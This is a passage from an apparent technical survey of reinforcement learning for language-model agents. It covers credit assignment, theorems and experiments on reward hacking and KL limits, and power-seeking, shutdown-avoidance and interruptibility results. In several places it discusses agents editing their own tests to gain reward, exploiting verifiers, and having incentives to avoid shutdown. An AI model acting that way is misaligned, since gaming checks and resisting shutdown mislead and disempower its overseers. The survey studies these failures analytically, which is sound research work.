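Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about turns in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems with Python. After 400 steps, the model scored 89.8% on AIME 2025 with token-level values, and 87.3% and 85.8% with two kinds of turn-level value. A turn in this task can contain pages of reasoning, so a single score for it loses more information than a single score for a short command such as "open drawer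 2".

The turn-level versions in this test were also at a disadvantage because of the values they subtracted. One used the value at the turn's last token, and the other used the average value across all the turn's tokens. Both reflect what the model has already written in that turn, so subtracting them removes part of the credit the turn should receive. Turn-PPO and VETTA use the value before the turn begins.

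The full method, SAO, runs only one episode per prompt, which suits settings where nobody can replay the same situation eight times. Its advantages skip the environment's text by comparing the value at the end of one turn with the value at the start of the next:

δ = r + γ V(first token of next turn) − V(last token of this turn)

SAO scored 97.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 93.5% for GRPO with the same clipping rule. Replacing SAO's value network with a running average of past rewards lowered its score to 79.8%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, SAO solved 29.8% and GRPO 27.0%, a difference of only 14 issues. Hou and colleagues report that Z.ai used SAO to train GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter open model, so value networks are being used to train agents at large scale.

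Finer credit assignment may not be necessary for agents to solve new problems. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), agents trained with GRPO, GiGPO or PPO all stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts per task grew, whereas base models often catch up in single-response mathematics.

### One reward per episode is still common

Most of these methods change how the algorithm distributes credit but keep the same source of reward. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) still assumes a single reward on the final token of the whole episode. According to *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, a common foundation for agent training is GRPO with the same advantage applied to every token the model wrote.

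The limited evidence in developers' reports is consistent with this account. *GLM-5* notes that its predecessor, GLM-4.5, learned agent tasks from outcomes. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the company Cursor, lists better use of long-term training signals as future work.

Even with one reward per episode, implementers have to choose whether a sample is an episode or a turn. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld with a success that took 14 turns and a failure that took 50. The average reward is 0.5 if each episode counts once. If the software stores every turn as a separate sample, the average is 14/64, or 0.22, and the successful episode's advantage before normalisation rises from 0.5 to 0.78. Long failures can therefore change the update for reasons unrelated to the quality of the actions.

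### Can an episode still be one action?

An episode with one final reward can be treated as a bandit round if the action is a contingent plan and the outcome is random. We can think of the plan as drawn before the episode starts, with a reply for every history the model could encounter. The task is the context, the full set of replies is the arm, and randomness in the environment determines which replies are used and what reward results. This bandit has the same expected reward as the training objective, and REINFORCE gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient, so training on whole episodes is sound in principle, though noisy.

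The transcript can't serve as the arm, because the environment produced part of it. The list of the model's actions isn't enough, because whether an action such as "edit the second file" is good depends on the test result before it.

The bandit model misrepresents the KL penalty even when its arms are contingent plans. A penalty on the distribution over plans would count every changed reply, including replies to histories that never occur, whereas the usual penalty weights each changed reply by how often its history occurs. The bandit model therefore describes the objective and expected update of unpenalised training, but not the end point of penalised training.

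Several parts of sequential decision theory that don't matter for a single response become important when the model acts in an environment. Transitions are unknown, so predicting them can help. States recur, gathering information can improve later decisions, and the agent has to remember what it has learned about a hidden state. An early action can also permanently change which later ones are possible. A coding agent can delete a file, use up its budget, or edit the tests that determine its reward.

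## Which results on misspecified rewards still hold?

A coding agent that edits its own tests can get full reward without fixing the bug, which is an example of reward hacking. Several theorems describe when an imperfect reward allows this and how much a KL limit protects against it. One assumes a rich set of available policies, another an unbounded reward, and a third an idealised base model, so each premise has to be checked separately for language model fine-tuning.

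### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. Writing J for expected reward, this means that two available policies π and π′ have

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) proves a theorem about any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The theorem covers any finite decision process, including the token-level MDP and the contextual bandit. Restricting the set to policies that are nearly optimal, nearly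 deterministic, or within a KL limit of the base model doesn't help, because each of these sets also contains an open set.

A finite set of policies always allows an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, provided the policies' visit counts (how often each one takes each action in each state) don't all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues stated the theorem without this condition, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added. The original version fails for two policies, because any proxy that distinguishes them either agrees with the true reward or reverses it.

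Suppose a verifier in the four-response example accepts AB, which has a true reward of 1, and BB, which has a true reward of 2. The verifier is unhackable among the four policies that always write the same response, because it never scores a worse one higher. It becomes hackable when policies can randomize. A policy that writes BB 90% of the time and AA 10% of the time has a true reward of 1.8 but passes only 90% of the time, so it scores lower than always writing AB, which has a true reward of 1. With three such prompts, the verifier is hackable even among deterministic policies. Writing AB on all three scores higher than writing BB on two and AA on one, but has a lower true reward.

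The main theorem assumes that the set of policies contains an open set. Real networks don't meet this assumption, because a network with ten billion parameters can represent only a tiny fraction of the possible distributions over 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ responses. The conclusion still nearly always holds. If the gradients of the expected proxy reward and the expected true reward are nonzero and point in different directions at any setting of the parameters, some small step raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A proxy can therefore be unhackable only if the two gradients point in the same direction wherever both are nonzero.

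The Bayesian model affects the result more, because it includes only one curve of policies, the tilted distributions for different values of β. By the covariance law, mean true reward falls as β shrinks only where true reward has a negative covariance with the proxy. The hackable verifier above is safe by this standard, because its mean true reward rises steadily from 0.44 to 1.05 as β shrinks. Distribution matching with a fixed target is narrower still, since it compares the base model with a single end point. The theorem therefore transfers to the token-level MDP and the bandit, but it shows only that a harmful improvement exists somewhere. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

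### What a KL limit guarantees

A KL limit can't make a proxy unhackable, but it can limit the damage. The penalised objective with a coefficient of 1 never exceeds log Z, so for any function f of the response,

E_π[f] − KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ log E₀[exp f]

where E₀ is the average under the base model. Let V be a true value between 0 and 1, with a mean of m under the base model, and set f = t(m − V) for some positive t. A standard result, Hoeffding's lemma, puts the right-hand side at no more than t²/8. Dividing by t gives

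m − E_π[V] ≤ KL/t + t/8

The bound is tightest at t = √(8 KL), where it equals √(KL/2). The same argument limits a rise in value, and the resulting two-sided bound is Pinsker's inequality for an average value. A divergence of 0.02 nats can change the true value by at most 0.1. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1, and at 10 nats it is 2.2, which is too large to constrain a value between 0 and 1.

Rare events show why larger limits give so little protection. Raising the probability of an event from q to p requires a divergence of at least

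p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The table applies this to something that the base model does once in 10,000 samples.

| Probability after training | Minimum KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.036 |
| 10% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 3.9 |
| 100% | 9.2 |

The same arithmetic applies to good behaviour. If the base model gives a correct answer 1% of the time, training it to always give that answer requires a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, which is too large for Pinsker's inequality to be informative. A KL limit tight enough for a strong guarantee would therefore also prevent much of what developers want from training.

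The limit on divergence has to apply to complete responses, because 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. An average over prompts can also hide a large divergence, since an average of 0.02 nats allows 20 nats on one prompt in a thousand.

A penalty also gives a weaker guarantee than a hard limit, and runs with neither get no guarantee. If a policy does at least as well as the base model on the penalised objective, then β KL is at most its gain in proxy reward. When the proxy lies between 0 and 1, that gain is at most √(KL/2), so KL ≤ 1/(2β²). Guaranteeing a KL of at most 0.02 nats this way requires β = 5. At β = 0.04, the gain is at most 1, so this argument only guarantees KL ≤ 1/β = 25 nats.

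These bounds hold in the token-level MDP, the bandit and the Bayesian model, because all three assign the same divergence to a complete response. They also hold for agents when the divergence is summed over all the tokens the model itself generates in an episode, so a long episode reaches the divergence limit sooner.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to unbounded rewards whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. No policy can gain more than σ√(2 KL), whatever algorithm trains it, where σ measures the spread of the reward under the base model. The bound can fail if the tails are heavier.

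### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a threshold t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The paper proves that with such an error, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, while its true value stays about the same.

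The proof builds a policy that nearly always copies the base model. With probability c/t, it instead gives a response whose error exceeds t, which adds at least about c to the average proxy reward. If the base model gives such responses with probability q(t), the cost is roughly

(c/t) log[(c/t) / q(t)]

For a heavy tail, log(1/q(t)) grows more slowly than t, at least along some sequence of thresholds, so the KL divergence can shrink to zero. The table shows the exact KL divergence for c = 10 with a heavy tail, q(t) = 1/t², and an exponential tail, q(t) = e⁻ᵗ.

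| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

"Catastrophic" here means only that training achieves nothing. If true value lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy 0.011 nats from the base model has an average true value within about 0.07 of the base model's.

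Kwa and colleagues also prove the theorem for decision processes with deterministic transitions in which the reward depends only on the final state, so it applies to both the token-level MDP and the bandit. In the Bayesian model, a heavy-tailed reward makes Z infinite, so there is no tilted distribution to converge to. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar result for distribution matching, with the base model conditioned on a proxy reward above some threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually selects only for error, and the average true value returns to that of the base model.

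If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, then the true value of the penalised optimum grows without limit as β goes to zero. Independence is a strong assumption, and the researchers say it seems to fail in practice.

They then tested two reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses written by a Llama 2 chat model looked approximately normal, and results on random tokens were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched directly for text that the larger reward model overrated. Using the best such text in 1% of responses would increase the KL divergence from the original model by about 13 nats and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03. These reward models are small and old by now, but the tests give no sign that the theorem describes ordinary training with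 a reward model.

A verifier that returns 0 or 1 cannot give any response an extreme reward, so the premise fails, but exploits are still possible. Suppose the base model actually solves a hard problem once in a million attempts and passes through an exploit once in 10,000. If we condition on passing, 99% of responses are exploits, and the resulting distribution has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the base model. On a problem that the base model actually solves half the time, the same exploit would make up only 0.02% of passing responses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes such exploits, from guessed answers with fabricated reasoning to agents rewriting their tests.

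### When the base model only imitates people

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that even under a strict KL limit, a policy can stay close to the base model and still behave very differently from the people whose text the base model learned to predict. Suppose people never take a certain action but the base model gives it a probability of 0.001. A policy identical to the base model has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from people.

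Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, which mixes all computable predictions and gives shorter programs more weight. The predictor is trained on the actions of trusted people, then used as the base model for an agent with an imperfect reward. The theorem states that after an unprecedented event, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible reward with limited KL divergence from the base model. The limit depends on how simply a program can describe the reward, the event and the required level of reward, but not on how much human behaviour was in the predictor's training data.

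Any program in the mixture can be modified by adding the instruction "after event E, search for actions that maximise reward." If E has never happened, the original and modified programs have made identical predictions, so the data cannot distinguish them. If the instruction takes b extra bits, the predictor still gives the modified programs at least 2⁻ᵇ times the weight of the originals. Switching to the reward-maximising policy then adds at most about 0.69 nats of KL divergence from the predictor per extra bit. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and this happens extremely slowly.

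The theorem matters little for a bandit with short responses and more for an agent with a long episode, because the limit on total divergence is likely to be larger for the agent. An instruction of 1,000 bits would use up to about 690 nats, far more than a single response is likely to be allowed. An agent allowed an average of 0.001 nats per token over a million tokens can use 1,000 nats. The theorem also shows only that the policy exists within the limit, and training still has to find it.

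Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. The model played a teacher, and another copy of it played the student. The reward was a sentiment classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. The network's design prevented the policy from exceeding a total KL budget for each 256-token conversation.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier reliably scored this as neutral, giving 0.5 per turn. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. Most of the 20 nats were used on the first few silences, after which the base model itself assigned a high probability to more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's conversations better than the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time, and better than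 the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time.

A policy 10 nats from the base model can always produce an event that the base model produces once in 22,000 samples. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the policy was probably further from human behaviour than from the base model. The experiment supports the idea that a policy diverges from the base model mainly when it starts a simple pattern, and adds little divergence by continuing it. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the share of silent turns stayed about the same or rose. The experiment doesn't test the claim about unprecedented events, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward.

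The proposed remedy replaces the predictor with a pessimistic one, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people assigns it. It asks for help when those probabilities add up to less than 1. Under the remedy's assumptions, a limit on KL divergence from this predictor is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people themselves. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute this predictor.

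### Penalising actions or their consequences

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a penalty should apply to the states a policy visits as well as to how it chooses actions. They describe both with the occupancy measure μ(s, a), the discounted share of time a policy spends in state s taking action a. A proxy reward is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy.

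Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward:

(true gain) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) [(proxy gain) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy, and χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1 measures how far the new occupancy measure, μ, is from the old one, μ₀. The proof standardises both rewards and isolates the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. That part has variance 1 − r² under the same policy, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far its mean can move.

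Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score, shows how useful the bound is in a bandit. When no two responses tie, its KL divergence from the base model is log n − (n − 1)/n, and Mroueh gives its χ² divergence as (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Suppose the proxy scores for a prompt are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.9 with the true reward.

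| n | KL (nats) | Proxy gain (standard deviations) | Guaranteed true gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | −0.10 |

Even with a very good proxy, the guarantee ends before n reaches 64, though the actual result may be much better. For example, if the two rewards were jointly normal, the true gain would always be 0.9 times the proxy gain.

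In the bandit, penalising occupancy and penalising actions are equivalent for every divergence of this family, because each episode has only one action. In the token-level MDP, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that they are equivalent for the KL divergence, since only one path leads to each text. This doesn't extend to χ². In the four-response example, a policy that always writes BB has a χ² divergence of 4 at the first token and 9 at the second, for a total of 13. Over whole responses the divergence is (1 + 4) × (1 + 9) − 1 = 49, because the probability ratios multiply. A token-by-token χ² penalty can therefore miss most of the divergence that the theorem uses.

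For general environments, they prove that no penalty on the average divergence between action distributions can rule out a policy that improves the penalised objective while lowering the true reward. This is because tiny changes at each step can add up to a very different outcome over many steps. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps per episode, and the base model deletes an important file with a probability of 1 in 100,000 at each step, or in about 1% of episodes. If training raises the probability to 1 in 1,000 per step, the agent deletes the file in 63% of episodes, but the divergence per step is only 0.0036 nats.

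However, summing the KL divergence over the steps up to the deletion gives 2.29 nats, and the divergence between the two distributions of the file's final state is 2.26 nats. A KL penalty summed over the episode therefore captures almost all of the change. Averaging the penalty over tokens instead would restore the loophole.

A smaller difference between token and occupancy penalties remains, and it depends on how the state is defined. If the state is the full history, the states again form a tree. If the state is the condition of the files, many histories lead to the same state, so an agent can reword its commands without changing its occupancy. A token penalty penalizes that rewording. An occupancy penalty does not, which leaves all of the allowed divergence for changes that affect the files.

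Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings. In a simulation of insulin dosing, where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, unpenalised training lowered the true reward from the base policy's −72,600 to −599,000. With the best settings, a KL penalty on actions gave −73,400 and a χ² penalty on state-action occupancy gave −47,600. For a chat model, where they treat penalties on actions and on occupancy as equivalent, the base reward was 16.37. A χ² penalty raised it to 16.94 and a KL penalty to 16.81, a difference within the variation between runs. They expect penalties on actions and on occupancy to diverge for language model agents, but they did not test any.

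### How true reward rises and falls

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study at OpenAI with GPT-3 models. Human judgements were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the true objective. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of them. As they optimised against a proxy, its score kept rising while the true score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the true score followed

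d(α − β′d) for best-of-n, and d(α − β′ log d) for PPO

where α and β′ are fitted constants, different for each method. The researchers chose the first formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score. The tilted distribution reaches a given proxy score with the least KL, so the PPO runs must have been far from it. KL is also a poor measure for comparing methods, because they can need such different amounts of it to reach the same score. When the researchers compared PPO and best-of-n at equal proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, and PPO reached a slightly higher peak in true reward. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping earlier, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

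*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of true reward. Training without a separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

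√min(log M, K)

The upper bound on a policy's gain depends on its KL budget and on how much information the comparisons carry about which responses are good. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by about 2.3 nats. Experiments tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true objective, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97–99% of the variation, but the experiments used best-of-n and tilting, not reinforcement learning.

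True reward falls only if the proxy's errors are concentrated in the responses that optimisation favours. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals a normally distributed true reward plus independent normal noise, true reward still rises with the proxy, but more slowly. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a simple case with the tilted distribution. Suppose 0.1% of the base model's responses are bad, and the proxy scores them 1 point above the good ones. The optimal policy produces bad responses 0.3% of the time at β = 1 and 96% of the time at β = 0.1.

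A developer who checks the proxy on 1,000 of the base model's responses would expect to see one bad response, so the proxy would look accurate. The paper proposes choosing responses for expert labelling from a distribution that covers what the optimised model might write. In experiments with clinical notes and flattery, correcting the proxy with these labels reduced reward hacking, while labels on the base model's responses did not. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that a proxy's accuracy among high-reward responses matters more than its average accuracy.

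True reward does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy with the same error on every response ranks them perfectly, so best-of-n sampling can't do harm. It also summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

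In recent training runs that use rubrics (lists of criteria that a language model checks), the true score still rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions was also scored on a separate, harder medical test. This true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score had risen to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

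Better checking helps with only some of these errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates cases where the training judge wrongly credits a criterion from cases where the rubric omits something important. Stronger judges reduced the first kind of error. But even strong judges preferred the trained model when they followed the rubric, while judges without the rubric preferred the base model. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

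## Which results on power-seeking, shutdown and reward tampering still hold?

A misspecified reward can teach a model to flatter its raters or pad its answers. Some of the best-known arguments about AI risk concern more drastic behaviour, such as gathering resources, resisting shutdown or altering the process that computes the reward. The theorems behind these arguments describe agents whose early actions determine what they can do later. Whether the theorems apply to a language model therefore depends partly on whether an action is a token, a whole response or a command on a real machine.

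### Why most rewards favour keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts with a finite MDP that has no reward function. It gives each state a reward, works out which actions are optimal, and repeats this for every way of rearranging the rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for any starting rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the other.

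The proof pairs reward functions with one another. Suppose going left leads to a room, and going right leads to a room with the same layout plus one more place to stay. If a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of the corresponding places in the two rooms makes right better. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

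Shutdown is an extreme case, because an agent that has shut down stays in one state forever. Turner and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, most rearrangements of rewards among states favour ending up somewhere other than any given terminal state. They measure a state's power by how well an optimal agent does from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a terminal state has a power of 1/2. If the agent can choose which of two states to stay in, the power is 2/3, the expected maximum of two such numbers.

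The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and acts optimally, and the word "most" in it counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. The researchers acknowledge that some rearrangements are more likely than others because developers try to choose good rewards. They add that it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

### Stopping a response is not shutting down

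Suppose a model writes A, B or a stop symbol at each step, with a limit of two letters. It can produce seven strings: the empty string, A, B, AA, AB, BA and BB. All but the empty string require the model to continue rather than stop immediately. If we assign seven different rewards to the strings in every possible order, continuing is optimal in 6 out of 7 cases.

The theorem's premises hold here if each finished string is its own terminal state and its score is the average reward. (If every finished string leads to one shared absorbing state, all policies end in the same place, and the result about terminal states predicts nothing.) But the theorem then predicts longer text, not control over the world. With a vocabulary of 128,000, only about one in 128,000 possible strings ends before the length limit, so an optimal model would hardly ever stop early. Real models usually do stop before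 the limit, even when training has lengthened their responses, as in Chaudhry's experiments.

In the contextual bandit, the seven strings are seven arms. The best arm is still a non-empty string 6 times in 7, but picking it keeps no options open, because every arm ends the episode. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that a count over actions can mean little. The character in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves. If every move except climbing down the ladder were fatal, a count over moves would make the best move a fatal one four times in five, even though most rewards for later outcomes would make staying alive the better choice.

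A base model breaks the symmetry between strings. Suppose it stops at once 90% of the time and writes each of the other six strings 1.7% of the time. One of the seven strings has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. At β = 1, the tilted distribution gives stopping at once a probability of at least 87%, whichever string has the reward. In the six cases where the reward is on a string that continues, continuing becomes more likely than stopping at once only when β falls below 1/log 49, or about 0.26.

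For long responses, lowering β to an ordinary value doesn't restore the symmetry. There are so many strings of 1,000 tokens that their average probability under the base model is at most about e^(−11,760). At β = 0.04, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies a string's relative probability by e^25, which makes no practical difference to a string that improbable. Almost all the strings that the theorem counts are gibberish about this improbable.

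A base model could also break the symmetry in a dangerous direction. Hubinger and colleagues expect that a pure predictor would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it were predicting an agent that would do so.

### What an environment brings back

The theorem has stronger implications when commands change something outside the text. Suppose a coding agent can leave each of two files in any of three versions, and the reward depends only on the final versions. If the agent shuts down at once, the files stay as they are. If it keeps running, it can reach all nine combinations, including the original one. If each combination has a different reward, running is optimal however the rewards are assigned. Shutting down at once is equally good only when the original combination has the highest reward, which happens in one ninth of the possible assignments.

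This argument applies to avoiding early shutdown but not to surviving indefinitely, because an agent that receives one score at the end of a task gains nothing by running after that.

The result also depends on what counts as a state. The theorem counts transcripts if the state is the full history, and real outcomes if the state is the condition of the files. In the second case, the agent usually sees only part of the state. Turner and colleagues leave partial observability to future work, and Turner and Tadepalli don't yet see how to apply their later result to partially observed processes with infinitely many states.

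### Dropping the assumption of optimality

That later result replaces optimality with a condition called retargetability. Let θ be a setting of the training process, such as its reward function, and let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The process is retargetable from A to B if every θ that leads to A has n rearrangements that lead to B, and no two of these θ share any of their n rearrangements. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

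Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Pac-Man, who can die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If death has the highest utility, swapping its utility with that of either fruit makes Pac-Man survive. Twice as many rankings of the three outcomes therefore lead to survival as to death. An agent that picks one of the outcomes at random also meets the theorem's condition, so the theorem doesn't require the agent to plan or be intelligent.

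But a training process has to be able to find the outcomes in B. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no reward could train it to go to another room. An algorithm that explores better can learn to fetch a sword from another room instead of a nearby key if their rewards are swapped. Coverage similarly limits which outcomes language model fine-tuning can reach. After Clay and colleagues tuned a model away from the solution to an AIME problem, neither of their rewards could restore that solution, so their training process was not retargetable to it.

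Turner and Tadepalli argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning agents were not yet dangerous in this way because they couldn't learn such complex sequences of actions, but they expected better algorithms to be more retargetable. Language model agents can now carry out long tasks with real tools, so the argument from limited ability is much weaker for them.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider what a trained agent would do in a new situation. They assume that the agent has learned a goal, meaning a reward function under which its behaviour in training was optimal. (Whether training on reward produces such a goal is a separate question.) They also assume that training picks at random among the many goals that fit the training data.

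The agent is then placed where it can shut down or continue, and where it can't reach any state from training. Rewards are never negative, and the shutdown state gives its reward only once. A state that the agent can revisit gives its reward on each visit, so if γ is high enough, its expected discounted number of visits exceeds 1. Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and such a state turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours continuing, without changing anything about training. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour continuing, which is at least 90% for nine states.

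A model can never revisit a state in the token-level MDP, so n is zero and the theorem makes no prediction. Environments do have states that a model can revisit, provided the state is defined as the environment's condition rather than the full history.

The assumption about the new situation fits, because in a tree no state from training can be reached from a new prompt. If the rewards of new states were free to vary at random, we could therefore infer nothing from training on one prompt about behaviour on any other. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, however, training on a single problem also made a model better at many others. Networks generalise, sometimes badly, and a random draw from all the goals compatible with training doesn't describe how they do it.

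### Objections to counting reward functions

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a related objection to the original theorem. An agent acts on the values it has. Many rearrangements of those values may favour some other action, but their number doesn't show that the agent could easily have had any of them. For example, someone who helps an old lady across the street isn't lucky to have avoided robbing her, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

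He also shows that the count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. In his example, he replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states where the agent can only do harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour entering it and never leaving. The stop symbol can be divided up in the same way. If a program records which of twelve interchangeable end markers closed an empty response, stopping at once leads to 12 of 18 outcomes. By this count, stopping is best two times in three, even though readers would notice no difference between the markers.

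A defender could answer that a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but accepting it means abandoning the counting argument. If the states within Dreamland can have about the same value, so can the states outside it, and we then need to know something about the agent's actual goals.

His other main objection is that resisting shutdown falls well short of disempowering humanity. Power in the theorem means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek it to help people. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to the idea that power is useful for most goals, but argues that many choices can't be ranked by how much power they give, so the idea often can't be used to predict behaviour. According to the paper, predictions should be better when an agent has a chance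 of near-absolute power.

These objections are strong against applying the counting theorems to language models, since neither the base model nor the reward is drawn at random. The concern about shutdown remains, though, because it doesn't depend on considering rearrangements of a reward function. If an agent earns 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, any shutdown before the end lowers its expected reward.

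### Learning from interruptions

Interrupting an agent while it learns can also give it an incentive to avoid shutdown. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time, rain forces someone to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although carrying boxes in is the more important job.

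They call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Two classical algorithms differ on this because they use different targets for the value of an action:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that actually follows

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. If a person forces the next action, Sarsa uses that action's value to update its estimate. Q-learning uses the value of the best available action instead, so the forced action doesn't affect the update. They repair Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the update with one that the agent's own policy would have chosen.

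The proof for Q-learning requires that the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action infinitely often. A language model can't return to an earlier text once it has added a token, so the proof wouldn't cover the token-level MDP even if developers used Q-learning. They normally use policy gradients, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods of that type can be fixed easily. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) groups policy gradients with Sarsa as unsafe in their usual form, though a simple modification sometimes helps.

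In REINFORCE, if an interruption lowers the reward, the update makes the actions that led to it less likely. Discarding the interrupted episodes doesn't reliably solve this, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce its own bias. Suppose a risky command works half the time and earns 1, and an overseer steps in whenever it is about to fail. A safe command always earns 0.8. If the developer discards the interrupted episodes and uses the average of the rest as the baseline, training makes the risky command more likely.

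Length limits may create a similar problem in ordinary fine-tuning, though this is inferred from the definitions and not an experimental finding. Suppose careful reasoning hits the limit half the time and is right in 90% of the responses it finishes, while a quick method always finishes and is right 60% of the time. If unfinished responses score zero, careful reasoning averages 0.45 against the quick method's 0.6, so training favours the quick method. If the developer leaves unfinished responses out of both the update and the baseline, careful reasoning appears to average 0.9.

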